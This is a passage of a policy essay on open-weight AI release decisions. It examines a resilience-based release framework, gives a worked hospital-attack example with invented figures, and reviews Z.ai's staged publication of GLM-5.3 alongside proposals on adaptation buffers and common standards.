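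| Extra protection that comes from wider participation, and the relative cost of attack and defence | Trials that give a model to some maintainers and not to others |
| How often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether evidence can stay in-house | Providers' refusal records and trials on the same incident log |

The four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for cyber capabilities could help with the top row but can't fill it, because it shows only roughly when an open model with similar abilities exists. A criminal group may have stolen a better model before then, or may need another three months to learn to use the open one.

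Some of the other evidence should be easier to collect. Providers already know which requests they refuse. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes reports of flaws found with AI to government and infrastructure defenders. It could record how long each repair takes, though the announcement gave no repair times.

Commey would also have laboratories state in advance what would make them reconsider a decision, such as the release of comparable foreign weights, a sharp fall in the cost of running a model, or defenders' failure to install promised repairs. A laboratory that had kept control of the weights could then publish them, but one that had already published could change only its plans for the next model.

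## A release rule that depends on how resilient society is

Commey wanted laboratories to state in advance what would make them reconsider a release. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework by Tse and colleagues that partly does this. Under the framework, developers should consider, before they publish a model's weights, how much harm the society receiving them can absorb. Tse and colleagues write that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

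### Four dimensions and three zones

The framework has developers judge a release on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment covers where people use the model, under which laws and with what oversight. With open weights this could be a bank, a clinic or somebody's bedroom.
- Threat source covers who or what could cause harm. Attackers range from ordinary users with a published jailbreak to organisations with a developer's resources.
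- Enabling capability is what the model can do without its safeguards. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by retraining it, which is what OpenAI tried to estimate for gpt-oss.
- Societal resilience includes public education about misinformation, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory checks on DNA orders.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth, resilience (R), determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together "outpace what R can absorb". Tse and colleagues give no scale or formula and ask for a holistic judgment. They conclude, however, that an open-weight model should reach any given threshold at a lower capability than a hosted one, because nobody can restrict its use later.

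The dimensions overlap. A law that makes DNA companies check their orders is part of the regulatory environment, but Tse and colleagues also list such checks under resilience. A developer could therefore count the same law twice, once as lower risk and once as greater capacity.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even from versions that other people have retrained to cause harm, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra protection, so the developer releases the model in stages, limits it to vetted users or keeps it hosted while deciding. In the red zone, the model crosses a red line for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release. If a model is found to be in the red zone after its release, other people have to deal with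 the consequences.

The yellow zone is the least convincing part. A staged release normally ends with everyone having the weights, without the restrictions that made the risk tolerable. Unless the developer has made the model safer or society has improved its defences by then, the last stage is as dangerous as an immediate release would have been. In describing the zone, Tse and colleagues set no condition for moving to that stage.

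### One model in two countries

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an open-weight model that is good at breaking into hospital software would triple the number of serious attacks on hospitals in each of two countries. Hospitals in the first country install patches within days and keep their most important machines on separate networks. Hospitals in the second run old software and share a few overworked technicians.

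| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year before release | 10 | 10 |
| Attacks a year after release | 30 | 30 |
| Share of attacks that hospitals stop | 80% | 20% |
| Hospital shutdowns a year before release | 2 | 8 |
| Hospital shutdowns a year after release | 6 | 24 |
| Shutdowns a year that the health service can absorb | 12 | 10 |

The model is equally capable in both countries, but it stays below the threshold in the first and crosses it in the second. The rule is appealing because it accounts for this difference, which a test of the model alone would miss.

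A company that hosts its model could act on this result by offering the service only in the first country, although resellers would probably get around the restriction. If a company publishes the weights for use in the first country, people in the second can download them the same day. Tse and colleagues refer to "the receiving society" as if there were only one, and don't explain how to choose between two.

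A developer could consider only its own country's resilience. Z.ai would then check whether Chinese hospitals were ready, and patients in other countries would bear the risk of a decision their governments had no part in.

The developer could also add the countries' figures together. The two countries would have 30 shutdowns a year and could absorb 22, so the developer would hold the model back. But with three countries like the first and one like the second, there would be 42 shutdowns and capacity to absorb 46, so the developer would publish. The second country would still have more than twice as many shutdowns as it could manage, and spare capacity in the other countries' health services would be of little use to its patients.

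A third possibility is to base the rule on the least resilient country. Hardly any capable model would pass, because some country is always unprepared. The second country's hospitals would also be unable to use the model to defend themselves.

The right choice probably depends on the harm. A ransomware attack on a hospital mainly hurts that hospital's patients, so a developer could reasonably weigh that harm against benefits elsewhere, as long as it reported the two separately. A pathogen released in the least prepared country can spread to all the others, so that country's weaknesses put every country at risk.

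The small increases that Bengio and colleagues warned about also use up this capacity, because every developer's releases draw on it. In the first country, each release of this kind adds four shutdowns a year, so the first brings the total to 6, the second to 10 and the third to 14, which is more than the country can absorb. In practice, later models would add less, since attackers already have the earlier ones. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold, but a developer can't easily see what its competitors are about to release.

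### Counting future defences

Tse and colleagues also argue that open release can strengthen society's resilience in ways that hosted models cannot, by letting defenders build local protections and share safety tools. If they are right, releasing a model changes the resilience that the developer is supposed to consider when deciding whether to release it.

Suppose the developer expects hospitals in the second country to use the model to find their own weaknesses, and then to stop 70 per cent of attacks instead of 20. Shutdowns would fall from 24 a year to 9, and the health service could absorb 10, so the model passes on this forecast. But suppose the improvement happens steadily over two years. Hospitals would stop an average of 45 per cent of attacks in that period and suffer 33 shutdowns, while the health service could absorb only 20. Even if the forecast were correct, the country would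 suffer more harm over those two years than it could manage.

The threshold depends on resilience "at the time of release", so the framework is not strictly circular. Tse and colleagues also warn that release lowers the net risk only if defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers. But they don't tell developers to leave expected benefits out of the calculation, and they even suggest that joint safety work by users of open models might allow higher capability thresholds over time. A company that wants to release a model could easily treat that possibility as a reason to raise the threshold now.

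A stricter version would count only defences that people have already installed and tested, and record expected benefits separately, with a date for checking them. But a country that needed the model to become resilient would then never qualify to receive it. The developer could avoid this by staging the release, giving the model first to that country's hospitals or their security firms and publishing the weights only when the protection is working. This is in effect a defender-first window that ends when defenders are ready instead of on a fixed date.

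### What someone could measure beforehand

Any version of the rule needs a measure of resilience, which the framework doesn't supply. Most of the factors that Tse and colleagues name are activities, such as running education programmes. A government can run a programme on spotting scams without knowing whether anyone has become harder to deceive. The table lists some possible measures of results.

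| Harm | What a government could measure before a release | What the measure would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on hospital software | Days from the release of a patch to its installation, and hours to restore systems from backup in an unannounced drill | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
| An engineered pathogen | Share of disguised test orders for dangerous DNA that suppliers catch | Attackers who make their own DNA |
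| Fake sexual images | Hours from a child's report to the removal of the image | Victims who never report |
| Fraud with imitated voices | Share of staged scam calls after which the bank stops the payment | Payments that don't go through a bank |

None of these measures gives a single number for R. Averaging them would make little sense because a country that catches every suspicious DNA order can still have hospitals that run unpatched software.

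The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework of 2025 is the closest thing to an index of societal resilience. It proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability to AI-related harm and its ability to cope and adapt. It is a method for choosing what to measure, and no developer appears to have used it to decide whether to release a model.

Experience in public health gives reason to be cautious about national rankings. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for epidemic preparedness. Both then had more COVID-19 deaths per person than many lower-ranked countries. The index recorded capacities such as laboratories and plans, but could not measure how well governments would use them.

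Exercises come closer to measuring performance. In 2022 the European Union's cybersecurity agency ran one that simulated attacks on health services. But the organisers have to imagine the attack, and a new model may do something they didn't think of.

A better test would use the unreleased model as the attacker. During a staged release, testers could have it attack copies of a few hospitals' networks while the hospitals' usual staff defended them. They could count the shutdowns, let the staff make repairs and run the attack again. The developer would publish the weights only when the number of shutdowns fell below a limit set in advance, which would give the yellow zone the condition it lacks. AISI already has simulated networks, though without defenders. The results would cover only a few hospitals in one country, but the test would involve the model being released and the people who would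 have to deal with it.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues' example of a staged release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August 2026. Z.ai had added exercises in finding software flaws to the model's training, and it writes in the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability then grew faster than expected. By Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding and confirming flaws, just above the 83.8 per cent of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On a test of building attacks, it scored 54.4 per cent, far below Mythos 5's 78 per cent. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that nobody had independently verified the results.

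It is unclear even how much scrutiny GLM-5.3 needed. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for open models that exceed the best hosted models, standard evaluation for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below them. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of the best hosted models on one test and well behind them on the other.

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai planned to give the model to selected launch partners first. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as Z.ai's partners in searching for flaws. It is unclear whether the same teams carried out the safety evaluation. Accounts differ on who else had access. Tse and colleagues write that general access through Z.ai's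 service came after the partners' evaluation, but My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the model was available in Z.ai's coding products from the start.

Z.ai had planned to wait two weeks before publishing the weights. It published them on 25 August, after eleven days, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

Z.ai released the weights with a licence and a *GLM-5.3* model card, which lists benchmark scores and explains in detail how the company obtained them. noze welcomed these notes because other people can use them to repeat or dispute the tests. But the card gives no results from the safety evaluation, so readers can't learn what the partners tried, what Z.ai changed in response, or how dangerous the model becomes when somebody retrains it for attacks. Tse and colleagues call testing the model after such retraining a necessary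 step before any open-weight release. Z.ai may have done this and kept the results private, but then outsiders have to take the company's word.

Some of the safeguards Z.ai announced could only work on the hosted service. The company said it would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, and that it had systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Tse and colleagues suggest controlled downloads as an option for risky models, but Hugging Face lists *GLM-5.3* as not gated, so users don't have to apply for access.

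The licence does require a security review by Z.ai, but only for companies that host models for others and have revenue above $10 billion. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has no such condition. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model. Flash is also the version Anthropic used in its Chrome test.

Z.ai had some evidence about resilience when it made its decision. Since GLM-5.2's release in June, Z.ai's partners had used its models to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them decades old. Z.ai rated 1,097 of these as medium to high in severity, though Axios reported them as critical and high. The company set up a public ledger to track the disclosures. My Big Plunge reports that 53 findings, about 2 per cent, were public when Z.ai made the announcement, and that the rest were under embargo while it notified the affected projects.

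The number of these flaws that had a fix on 25 August would have been a direct but partial measure of how ready software maintainers were for the model, but Tse and colleagues don't mention it. Some maintainers had known about their flaws for more than eleven days, but Anthropic's experience suggests that many fixes take months. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai started a programme called Open Source Shield, which audits selected projects and gives their maintainers access to a model for defensive work. The programme could well raise resilience, but it started only eleven days before the weights came out.

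Z.ai helped write the framework, developed the model and judged whether the model was ready. Tse and colleagues write that the company published the weights only once its safety evaluations were complete. Their source is Z.ai's post on X of 14 August, eleven days before the weights were released, so it is evidence only of what the company intended to do.

Concordia is not a fully independent judge either, because it wrote the framework with Z.ai after praising the company's release. In August one of Concordia's researchers, Gabriel Wagner, told Reuters that Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory he knew of to publicly delay an open release for safety reasons. Z.ai deserves credit for the delay, since it had commercial reasons to publish at once.

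An outside evaluation would have needed more time. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. At the same pace, an evaluator who received GLM-5.3 on 14 August would have finished on 5 September.

### Adaptation buffers and the role of governments

In 2025 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that societies should use the time before an AI capability spreads to build defences, instead of relying on attempts to stop the spread. A new capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and becomes cheap and widely available later. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". Unlike a defender-first window, the buffer doesn't depend on a developer choosing who gets early access. For example, a hospital can start separating its networks without having the new model.

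This proposal counts time from when the capability first appears, which may be long before anyone plans an open release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights 20 weeks later. A health ministry that started preparing in April had those 20 weeks, while one that waited for Z.ai's announcement had eleven days.

To use a buffer, a government has to know that a capability has arrived, estimate how long it will take to spread, and have money ready for the response. For cyberattacks, AISI's tests of frontier models and its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag provide much of the information needed for the first two. Having money ready is harder, because a ministry that sets its budget once a year could easily miss the whole buffer. In biology, many defences take years, so governments would have to begin on the basis of a forecast, before frontier models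 had the dangerous ability.

The idea of a buffer also leaves open what to do if time runs out before the defences are ready. The rule in the Concordia and Z.ai framework at least gives a developer a reason to wait, but one company's delay achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model a week later.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has called for common standards to address this problem. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They propose a tiered system in which developers may publish an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks. AI safety institutes, independent experts and international bodies would define the thresholds. Z.ai could still run its own tests, but these outside bodies would decide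 what counted as a pass.

Özcan and colleagues want governments to regulate how people use models, invest in resilience, and build public understanding and institutional expertise. They put more weight on preparedness than most proposals for restricting release do, and argue that even well-meant openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse. But governments would need legal powers over release, staff who can judge the evidence, and agreement with one another on the rules. In December 2026 the American government was still relying on voluntary tests of closed models.

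The Concordia and Z.ai framework depends on data from each country, even though it appears to require the least from governments because the developer makes the decision. A developer in Beijing can't find out how quickly hospitals in Kenya or Portugal install patches unless somebody there measures it and shares the result. If a ministry published the figures, it would show attackers which hospitals to try first. It could share them in confidence with an evaluator it trusted, but might be reluctant to share them with a foreign company that wanted to release a hacking model.
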